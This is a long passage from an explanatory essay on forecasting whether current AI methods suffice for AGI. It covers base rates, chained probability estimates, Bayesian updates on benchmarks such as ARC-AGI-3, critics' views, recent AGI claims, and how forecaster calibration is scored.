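| Constant rate, six advances since 1950 | 33% |
| Davidson's formula, with one in eight for the first year | 24% |
| Lindy's law on research effort that doubles every three years | 71% |

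The effort-based figure assumes that a year of a researcher's work is as likely to produce a new method today as in 2017. Alexander doubts this kind of assumption in general, because the easiest discoveries come first. He thinks growth in a field usually makes up for the increasing difficulty, so advances arrive at about the same pace. But he thinks AI has grown so fast that Lindy's law probably overestimates the wait.

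However, much of the growth has gone into improving current methods. LeCun describes industry research as "corralled", and Alexander thinks leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. Alternatives do attract funding, and LeCun's AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion, according to Brown University (2026). But the estimate depends on the effort that goes into finding a new method, which may have grown more slowly than total effort.

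AI systems are also starting to do some of the research. Genewein and colleagues think this process has only just begun and could speed up progress a great deal. Faster research would bring both a new method and improvements to the current one sooner. If it speeds up both equally, the answer to the first-system question barely changes.

### Splitting the question into steps

A forecaster can break the question into steps instead of counting past advances. For AGI to need a new method, scaling would have to stop producing useful gains, this would have to happen before AGI, and researchers would have to fail to find a fix within the current paradigm.

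Whether scaling will ever stop is the least informative of these questions, since no exponential trend continues forever. The timing matters, and forecasters often get it wrong. Alexander notes that official forecasts predicted year after year that new solar power installations would level off, but installations kept growing. He dates the start of the scaling era to 2019, so with no other information, Lindy's law gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

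The same formula can give the first part of an estimate. Suppose scaling alone would reach AGI if it continued for five more years. The chance that it stops before then is 5/12, or 42%. If researchers would then have a 60% chance of finding a fix within the paradigm, the probability that AGI needs a new method is 0.42 × 0.4, or 17%. If scaling would need 15 years instead, the chance that it stops first is 68%, and the probability that AGI needs a new method rises to 27%.

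The possible shortage of training text shows what a fix might look like. *Will scaling work*, a debate written before reasoning training was widely used, includes the argument that images, video and repeated use of the same text would give only a one-time gain, whereas scaling needs exponentially more data. The remaining hope was to train models on data they had generated themselves, which the debate's sceptical side thought would be very difficult. Reasoning training later did something close to this, so it is a good example of a fix within the paradigm if it counts as a refinement.

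Having several possible fixes can also lead people to overestimate the chance that at least one will work. If someone lists five ways around a data shortage and gives each a 30% chance, the combined chance is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, only if the five succeed or fail independently. If all of them depend on a model being able to judge its own work, they could easily fail together, and the true figure could be closer to 30%.

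### A trillion times more computing power

Daniel Kokotajlo uses a thought experiment to separate the need for new ideas from the need for more computing power. If every computer had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, would researchers have built transformative AI by the end of 2020? Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, took about 3 × 10^23 calculations to train. In the thought experiment, a similar project could use about 10^35.

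Kokotajlo suggested five projects for this budget. One was an agent with a network as large as the human brain, trained on tens of thousands of video games. Another was a huge language model that would break tasks into parts and hand them to copies of itself. The others were a simulation of evolution, a search through engineering designs and an approximate simulation of a brain. He thought each would probably lead to something transformative, and at first put the probability that at least one would succeed at 90%.

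After talking to sceptics, he lowered this to 80% by adding up the chances of failure: about 5% that scaling would break down and the projects that didn't depend on it would fail too, 10% that long tasks would need far more training than even this budget allowed, and 5% for something he hadn't thought of. Another researcher gave 70%, with a 90% chance that the computing power would be enough in principle and an 80% chance that people would adapt to it in time. Only the 90% figure is about whether the ideas available at the time were sufficient.

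An answer of 80% can still leave real doubt about whether existing methods will reach AGI on a realistic budget. One participant in *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or factor of ten) makes this objection with an analogy. We could know that a trillion dollars would be enough to make something and still have little idea whether anyone could make it for much less. Kokotajlo replies that nobody has a good reason to put all their probability near the trillionfold mark. He thinks even a cautious person who answers 80% should give about a 20% chance that a millionfold increase or less would be enough.

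If the computing power for the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year from its 2020 level, it would be a million times larger by about 2030 and a trillion times larger by about 2040. The cautious person would then give the methods of 2020 about a 20% chance of being enough by 2030.

The thought experiment may not be only about existing methods. Kokotajlo included the simulation of evolution in case current networks lacked some essential ingredient, which the search might then find. If that ingredient were a new way of learning, many people would call it a new paradigm, even though it came from 2020's ideas plus computing power. Anyone who uses the thought experiment to answer the sufficiency question has to decide whether an automated discovery counts as a new paradigm.

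### Multiplying ten steps

The best-known estimate built from separate steps is much lower. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, ran an essay contest on the probability of AGI by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten conditions, estimated the chance of each one given the ones before it, and multiplied these probabilities. Their target was AI that does nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less and is in use on a large scale.

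| Condition | Chance, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
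| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

To support the 60%, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare AGI with simpler problems that were still unsolved in 2023. After a decade of work, researchers could not get a simulated worm with 302 neurons to crawl or eat. The paper also lists 31 forecasts of when self-driving cars would arrive, made between 1940 and 2023. Of the predicted dates, 27 had already passed. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of the forecasts came from the head of Tesla, and driverless taxis have since begun carrying paying passengers in several cities.

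The 60% covers algorithms of any kind, including those of a paradigm that nobody has invented yet, so someone who accepted the figure would have to give a lower probability that current methods suffice. The choice of method also has little effect on the final answer. If the first two conditions were certain, the product would rise only from 0.4% to 1.7%, because it would still include the conditions on cost, robots, factories and politics. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that AGI that is expensive, or good at only some kinds of work, is much more likely by 2043.

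In "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders acknowledge that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They name two errors that would make the result unfair: overlooking alternative routes to the goal, and giving each condition its ordinary probability instead of its probability given that the earlier ones have come true. They believe they avoided both. For example, they assume that if AGI were on the way, the world would build chip factories much faster, and that war and regulation would be more likely.

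The second error can be very large. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each has a 70% chance of success when considered alone. Multiplying gives 0.7^10, or 3%. But suppose the chances all depend on how hard AGI is. There is a 50% chance that it is easy, in which case each step has a 95% chance of success, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 45% chance. Each step considered alone still has a 70% chance, but the chance that all ten succeed is now 0.5 × 0.95^10 + 0.5 × 0.45^10, or 30%. Success at the first step is evidence that the problem is easy, so it raises the second step's chance to 79%, and if the first nine steps succeed, the tenth has a chance of almost 95%. A person who imagines each step separately will tend to write down 70% for all of them.

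Strength in one step can also make up for weakness in another. A critic of the 2043 paper compared its method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average. For independent quantities with symmetrical distributions, the correct answer is 50%, but this method gives 1/32, or 3%. Efficient algorithms could similarly make up for expensive chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had used conditional probabilities, and their estimate of running costs does combine software with hardware. The objection is stronger against the separate requirement that AGIs learn faster than people, since a system that learned slowly might still design its successor.

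A shorter chain has fewer steps where these errors can go unnoticed. The estimate from the three questions about scaling needs only two probabilities. A forecaster can check the second by imagining that scaling has just stalled and asking what researchers would try next.

### From the probability to a date

Once a forecaster has a probability *p* that current methods suffice, it can weight the two scenarios in a forecast of when AGI will arrive, as in the earlier example:

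P(AGI by a given year) = *p* × (chance by then if current methods suffice) + (1 − *p*) × (chance by then if they don't)

If the two chances are 70% and 20%, lowering *p* from 0.6 to 0.3 moves the answer from 50% to 35%, so two people who disagree by 30 points about methods will disagree by only 15 points about the date.

The formula uses the answer to the sufficiency question, not the first-system question. Forecasters using it can easily count the same doubt twice. One who expects scaling to stall for good should lower *p* but not the 70%, because the 70% applies only if current methods are good enough.

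The 20% is harder to estimate because it combines the wait for a new method with the time needed to turn that method into AGI. The rival ways of counting apply only to the wait.

### From a new method to AGI

Effective Altruism Forum users debated how long the second stage would take in October 2025. In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Bouchard argued partly that LLMs would not lead to AGI, and that even if the right paradigm were discovered soon, it would be extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI in seven years.

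A critic who also doubted that LLMs would reach AGI thought this far too confident. The critic argued that in 2018 only a paper or two had been written about LLMs, and no AI system could pass a school science test for 13-year-olds. Seven years later there were about 40,000 papers on them, and companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Anyone who in 2018 had called such a change extremely unlikely would have been wrong. The critic said that an estimate of below 20% would have been close enough not to dispute.

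Bouchard answered with slower examples. About four decades passed between an early form of backpropagation in 1970 and AlexNet, and 73 years between the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943 and AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol. Bouchard concluded that nobody could know which comparison applied. The critic replied that this shows only that seven years might not be enough, not that it is almost certainly too short. The critic is right about this, because not knowing which example applies is a reason to spread probability over all of them.

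The examples differ mainly in the point from which they count the time. LeCun told Manyika that deep learning was one of the ideas that took decades to get from research to industry. But within eighteen months of the first papers showing that it improved speech recognition, nearly every speech recogniser on mobile phones was using it. A new method today would not have to wait for faster computers, as early neural networks did. Alexander similarly thinks that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. Researchers may also have already published the basic idea behind the next method, as with LeCun's design.

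A new method would not keep all of the transformer's efficiency gains, though. If efficiency has tripled every year since 2017, it has risen about 20,000-fold in nine years. Some of the small changes behind that gain, such as better data, would probably work for other kinds of network, but others suit only the transformer, and researchers would have to find replacements. A better method could therefore look worse than the transformer for some time, which casts doubt on Alexander's suggestion that progress would resume from where it had stalled.

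The length of this second stage has a large effect on the forecast. For AGI by the end of 2040, 14 years away, a new method that needs seven years of development has to appear within the next seven. Lindy's law gives that a chance of 7/16, or 44%. Here are the results for three development times, if the chance of AGI by 2040 is 70% when current methods suffice and the first new method is always good enough:

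| Time from new method to AGI | Chance by 2040 if current methods don't suffice | Overall chance, *p* = 0.6 | Overall chance, *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 57% | 65% | 61% |
| 7 years | 44% | 60% | 52% |
| 12 years | 18% | 49% | 34% |

Halving *p* lowers the overall chance by only four points if development takes two years, but by 15 points if it takes 12. All the figures in the second column are too high if the first new method might also fall short. A forecaster who gives that method a 50% chance of being enough, and ignores any later methods, should halve them. With a seven-year development time and *p* at 0.3, this lowers the overall chance of AGI by 2040 from 52% to 36%.

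## Adjusting the estimate for what current systems can and cannot do

The *p* in that table can come from a base rate or from a chain of steps, but neither method takes much account of what today's AI systems can do. A new benchmark score or mathematical proof should raise *p* only if it was more likely in a world where current methods suffice for AGI than in one where they don't. The forecaster estimates the chance of the result in each world and divides the first by the second to get the likelihood ratio.

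### How far one result should move an estimate

The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds:

odds after the result = odds before it × P(result if current methods suffice) ÷ P(result if they don't)

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% probability that current methods suffice, then sees a result that had an 80% chance of occurring if they do and a 40% chance if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability rises to 67%. Three independent results of this strength would multiply the original odds by 8 and raise the probability to 89%.

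AI results are rarely independent, though. If a developer gives its model a better memory, the model may improve on a puzzle test, a coding test and a test of office work. Someone who has seen the first improvement would already expect the other two, perhaps with a 95% chance each if current methods suffice and 90% if they don't. Each of those two then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06, so all three results together bring the estimate to 69%, hardly more than the first did alone.

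A result can also be astonishing and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Someone who thinks current methods will stall just short of AGI expects almost the same successes as someone who thinks they will reach it. Each success rules out only one of the places where current methods might have stalled. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that current methods are sufficient and divides the other 50% equally among five abilities where they might stall. When AI masters the first, that removes 10 points from the total, and the estimate rises to 50/90, or 56%. It reaches 63% after the second, 71% after the third and 83% after the fourth. A critic who puts the whole 50% on one ability shouldn't change their estimate until AI masters that one.

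### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

The fastest recent gain came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game-like worlds without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People with no preparation solved all 135 worlds, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, while every leading model scored below 1% in March 2026. The score for each level is the number of moves a good human player needed divided by the number the AI needed, squared, with a maximum of 100%. An AI that takes ten times as many moves as the person therefore gets 1%.

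The test comes from ARC Prize, a foundation co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, who has long been sceptical of LLMs. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, before scores rose, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*).

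| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept between requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best in March 2026 | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The GPT-5.5 figure is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and both Astra figures are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's two scores differ because of the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

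OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same scale.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the 62.7% as the fairer figure. It is fairer for comparing models, and the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% can't be due to the harness. But the 99.9% is more relevant to the sufficiency question, which, as worded earlier, is about a system together with the tools its developers supply. Keeping a model's reasoning also doesn't give it hints about a particular game. By contrast, when researchers built a harness by hand around one known game, Claude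 Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

*GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (Pixel Magazine, 2026) reports that after Astra's result, Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and that he now expects AGI sooner. He could still think AGI needs a new idea. A forecaster who in March gave a jump like Astra's a 20% chance of happening within six months if current methods suffice, and a 10% chance if they don't, should then have doubled their odds that current methods suffice.

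### Five abilities said to be missing

AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019) collects arguments published before LLMs were widely used. Critics named six capacities that AGI would need and that current methods might not be able to provide: building causal models, combining known parts in new ways, learning abstract rules, handling hierarchical structure such as grammar, transferring learning between tasks, and using common sense. Each argument can be disputed by denying either that AGI needs the capacity or that current methods can't provide it.

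By 2025, according to The Decoder, the AAAI's panel was concerned about long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Only causal reasoning is clearly on the earlier list too. LLMs had by then become fluent at grammar, mostly through scale. The panel's concerns remain central, and this section groups them into four abilities by combining memory with continual learning. It adds a fifth, sample efficiency, which is the ability to learn from little experience.

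Marcus argued in 2018 that training a system to human level would take more data than anyone could collect. The game-playing programs of the time seemed to support him. Sublime calculates in *The AI Race* (2024) that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, played for the equivalent of 44,750 human years. AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, needed about 200 years of practice, and at first it couldn't cope with maps it had not trained on. Astra, a more recent system, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels when it could keep its reasoning, and 51.7% fewer on average.

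But Astra learns a new game this quickly only after training on an enormous amount of data, and that training is still much less efficient than human learning. Transformer notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 50 hours, whereas Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles. Whether this inefficiency matters for AGI depends on whether a system needs to learn efficiently from scratch or only after broad training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment and doesn't mention a new architecture. Astra's gain therefore probably came from scale and training within the current paradigm, with help from the harness.

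Memory is harder because an LLM's weights stay fixed after training. Whatever it learns on the job is lost unless software stores it, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Added software now partly makes up for this limitation. In the standard setup, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning effort. When its reasoning was kept, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, which suggests that memory had limited its score more than reasoning ability had. But keeping a record of one game doesn't change the weights, so the model starts the next job no more skilled than before, apart from any notes it can reread. Nobody has shown that such notes can replace the months of practice that make a new employee an expert.

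Part of the case against long-term planning was LeCun's mathematical argument that a model that writes one word at a time has some chance of going wrong at each step. With a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error per step, it would get through 100 steps without one 37% of the time and through 1,000 steps almost never. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the errors are unrecoverable, because reasoning training teaches models to notice and repair mistakes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons at a 50% success rate were about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks.

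The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is a less tidy test. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Astra, so even the best agent fell short of the professional standard on most projects. The gains in planning probably came mostly from reasoning training and practice with tools, since the networks are still the same general kind of large model.

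The objection about causal reasoning was that networks learn which things occur together, but not what causes what. The AAAI chapter on AI with a physical body explains that an agent that only watches usually learns correlations, while one that acts can test and revise a causal model, and that having a body is sufficient for this but not strictly necessary. Developers now train LLMs to operate software and observe the results, so LLMs no longer only watch. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra wrote down each world's rules in a compact shorthand and used them to plan. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote programs for a maze game to handle navigation, combat and moving guards, and another to check its predictions against what happened. These abilities seem to come from training and tools. They are good evidence of causal modelling in worlds with fixed rules, but weaker evidence of it in a workplace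 or an economy.

Forecasters have the least evidence about physical abilities. Transformer points out that LLMs can't drive a car even though their training data covers driving, while Waymo's system can drive but can't write an article. LeCun's former team at Meta trained a robot with V-JEPA 2, a version of the design he favours, and it could move unfamiliar objects. The AAAI chapter identifies no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots and says researchers may already have some or most of the components. A forecaster can leave out physical abilities under the Hendrycks definition, but not under AI Impacts' definition, which covers "every task".

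AI has not fully mastered any of the five abilities. A forecaster who started with the even split above might decide that the results so far remove half the doubt about sample efficiency, planning and causal reasoning, and none of the doubt about memory and the physical world. The estimate would then rise from 50% to 50/85, or 59%. The change is modest despite the large gains on tests because most of the doubt was about abilities that the tests didn't measure or that AI has only partly mastered.

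### The critics and their predictions

In January 2022 LeCun said that an LLM would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He believed that no text in the world explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn it. GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this the following year.

This failure is strong evidence against the claim that text can't teach such facts. It is weaker evidence on whether LLMs can reach AGI, because many people who doubt that would still have expected GPT-4 to get the question right. If they had given it a 60% chance, and people who think current methods suffice had given it 95%, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.6. LeCun's example had also become well known by then, so GPT-4 may have been trained on discussions of it. And a model that can answer a question about a table might still be unable to do physical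 tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

LeCun's best argument, which doesn't depend on the table, is that a model trained to predict every word or pixel spends effort on details that nobody could predict. His world models would leave those details out of their abstract summaries and let a system test plans before acting, so the system should need much less experience. However, a network can also form abstract summaries while learning to predict words. Transformer notes that today's LLMs had to develop complex representations of language to predict it so well, and Astra can model unfamiliar games well enough to plan in them. LeCun could answer that those games are simple enough to describe in a few lines of text. Robots in unfamiliar homes would be a better test of his claim.

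Ilya Sutskever's doubts about scaling deserve attention because he helped to pioneer it. In late 2025 he argued that making today's systems 100 times larger would make a difference but not transform them, and that models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100 hours. This is a strong argument against relying on scale alone, but a much weaker one against small variations on current methods, because a return to research need not produce a new paradigm. Reasoning training, for example, came from research and kept the transformer.

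Chollet has a related explanation for why models do better on tests than at work. If the training data covered enough similar problems, a high score could reflect knowledge instead of the ability to acquire new skills, so he built a test in which prior knowledge would help very little. Astra's result is therefore harder for sceptics to dismiss than an exam score. They can still object that every world in ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and a definite goal, and that developers had six months to practise on similar games. ARC Prize acknowledges the first limitation and is considering how to test open-ended innovation next.

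Gary Marcus sees OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a vindication. He has campaigned for nearly a decade for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic world models, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he writes that Astra now creates and manipulates such models. Others would say that an LLM learned to take good notes. Both descriptions fit Astra's behaviour, so that behaviour can't settle which side was right. The ambiguity creates a problem for forecasters. If a successor to Astra reaches AGI, Marcus could call it a hybrid, but under the checkable question from earlier it would probably count as a refinement of current methods.

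Marcus's other claim, which is easier to test, is that models will do best where a computer can check the answer and run into many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. Astra's results fit this well, with 99.9% on closed games and about 21% on freelance projects. But the Remote Labor Index also shows that models are quickly getting better at open-ended work.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, bases most of his doubt about LLMs on their lack of continual learning. He points out that humanity invented language, science and industry without a teacher or a training set. People could do this because their brains change as they learn, so each new concept can build on earlier ones. A deployed LLM can add notes to its context, but this doesn't replace learning the subject, just as having a textbook on the desk doesn't make a beginner an expert. If he is right, better note-taking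 will eventually stop helping, however large the model.

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are the best available evidence against Byrnes's view. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check. AI also helped settle the Riemann hypothesis in November. Long proofs require a system to build new ideas on earlier ones, which is part of what Byrnes thought LLMs would struggle to do.

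However, mathematics is also where someone with Marcus's view would expect the most progress. A program can check each proof, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, whereas it may take years to find out whether a new business strategy works. The systems are also unreliable. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra solved two of 68 open problems, at a cost of up to $300 per attempt. Someone who doubted that LLMs could produce new ideas at all should therefore change their estimate more in response to the proofs than someone who doubts that LLMs can keep learning on the job.

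### Has AGI already arrived?

When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might later date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He went further in an interview, saying that, personally, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang of NVIDIA then repeated his claim that AGI had arrived.

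If the two statements are right, they settle the sufficiency question, because OpenAI was already selling Astra in September and every method in it counts as current under a cutoff at the end of 2026. They also settle the first-system question, because the first AGI would have used current methods. Whether they are right depends on the definition of AGI, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

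The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on artificial general intelligence, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game. It found evidence for several components of general intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. The only imitation game results it had were from earlier GPT models. It warned against combining the achievements of different systems. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from a more capable internal model, so it doesn't show that Astra could have found the proof.

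In 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, agreed on a stricter test for a bet. It consists of ten very different tasks, and success on eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. One task is to turn any published proof into a form that a computer can check. Astra's work on Navier–Stokes a few days later suggests that this may be within reach, although it involved only one proof.

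OpenAI's charter also sets a high bar, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in the launch materials. Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks, 41.4% on one for automating multi-step workflows, and about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, so it doesn't seem to meet the charter's definition. ARC Prize, whose test produced Astra's most striking score, also says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

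A forecaster can account for the possibility that Astra already meets their definition of human-level AI without being certain that it does. If they think there is a 5% chance that it does, and would otherwise put the probability that the current paradigm is sufficient at 60%, their estimate should be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6, or 62%.

### Which results would move the estimate most

A future result is most informative when the two sides give it very different probabilities. The next table starts from a 60% chance that current methods suffice, and its other inputs are illustrative guesses.

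| Future result | Chance if current methods suffice | Chance if they don't | New estimate if it happens | New estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, an AI built with current methods learns an unfamiliar job over several months and keeps improving | 50% | 10% | 88% | 45% |
| AI succeeds at eight of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks by the end of 2027 | 40% | 10% | 86% | 50% |
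| METR's time horizons stop growing for a year | 10% | 35% | 30% | 68% |
| AI proves another famous conjecture within a year | 95% | 90% | 61% | 43% |

Another famous proof would now barely change the estimate, because both sides expect one, but a year without any would be a surprise. The job test would change the estimate most, because it bears directly on the ability that today's systems replace with notes. If a system needed a new way of updating its weights to pass that test, its success would be evidence that current methods had lacked something important.

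The guesses in such a table must also be consistent with each other. The overall probability of a stall in time horizons is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 35%, or 20%. Weighting the two possible new estimates by their probabilities gives 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 67.5%, which equals the original 60%. A forecaster who expects the coming year's results to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

Some results would affect the two questions differently. If LeCun's start-up matched the best LLMs with a hundredth of the training data, developers would probably switch to its design. The first AGI would then be much less likely to use current methods, but the chance that LLMs could eventually have reached AGI would hardly change.

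## How calibration is measured and how AI forecasters have done

A forecaster who has worked through this evidence might put the chance that current methods suffice at 60%. Anyone deciding whether to rely on that figure would want to know how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of outcomes. Discrimination is the ability to tell events that will happen from events that won't, and a forecaster can have one without the other.

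Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, 40 of which happen. Ed says 40% every time. His calibration is perfect, but his forecasts don't show which events to prepare for. Fay splits the events into two groups of 50. She gives 70% to each event in the first group, where 35 happen, and 10% to each event in the second, where five happen. Her calibration is also perfect, and she discriminates well. Gus makes the same split but says 90% and 30%, so he discriminates as well as Fay, but all his probabilities are 20 points too high.

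Gus's mistake is easier to fix than Ed's. Anyone who knows about it can subtract 20 points from each of his forecasts, but no such adjustment would turn Ed's forecasts into Fay's.

### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and one who picks probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average. Ed averages 0.24, Fay 0.15 and Gus 0.19. Gus scores 0.04 worse than Fay, which is the square of his 20-point error (0.2 × 0.2).

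The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(*p*) if the event happens, −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

Lower logarithmic scores are also better. The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most for confident mistakes. If an event happens, forecasts of 10% and 1% have similar Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.98, but logarithmic scores of 2.3 and 4.6. A forecast of 0% has an infinite logarithmic score.

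Under both rules, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. Their expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The report affects only the second term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The expected logarithmic score, −*q* ln(*p*) − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), has a slope of (*p* − *q*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)), so it falls until *p* reaches *q* and then rises.

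A simpler rule that penalized forecasters by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration. Someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70%, but only 0.30 for forecasting 100%.

A single score is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. Suppose Ivy gives an event 20%, Jon gives it 50%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5 to 1 in Jon's favour. An observer who initially thought Ivy and Jon equally likely to have the right probability should now be 71% confident that Jon had it. If the event had not happened, the result would have favoured Ivy by 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 1.6 to 1.

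Their logarithmic scores, 1.61 and 0.69, differ by 0.92, which is the logarithm of 2.5. Differences in logarithmic scores therefore measure evidence directly, and they add up over independent questions. The ratio of the two Brier scores is also about 2.5, but only by coincidence. With forecasts of 10% and 50%, the Brier scores have a ratio of 3.2, while the evidence is 5 to 1.

The first AGI will provide one such comparison. If it uses current methods, the result will favour a forecaster who gave that outcome a 90% chance over one who gave it 60% by only 1.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour the forecaster who said 60% by 4 to 1.

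### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability to a type of event that happens 70% of the time. After *n* questions, the share that came true will typically differ from 70% by about √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ *n*), the standard error. With 20 questions, this is about 10 points, as large as the forecaster's mistake. There is a 24% chance that at least 16 of the 20 events happen, which would make the forecaster look perfectly calibrated or too cautious. With 100 questions, the standard error is 4.6 points, so the mistake is about two standard errors and starts to show.

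Comparing this forecaster with a rival who correctly says 70% gives a similar answer. Each question multiplies the odds in the rival's favour by about 1.03 on average, so it takes about 106 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1.

These calculations assume the outcomes are independent, which AI results rarely are. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.3, 100 questions provide only about as much information about a forecaster's average error as three independent ones.

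### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

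| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

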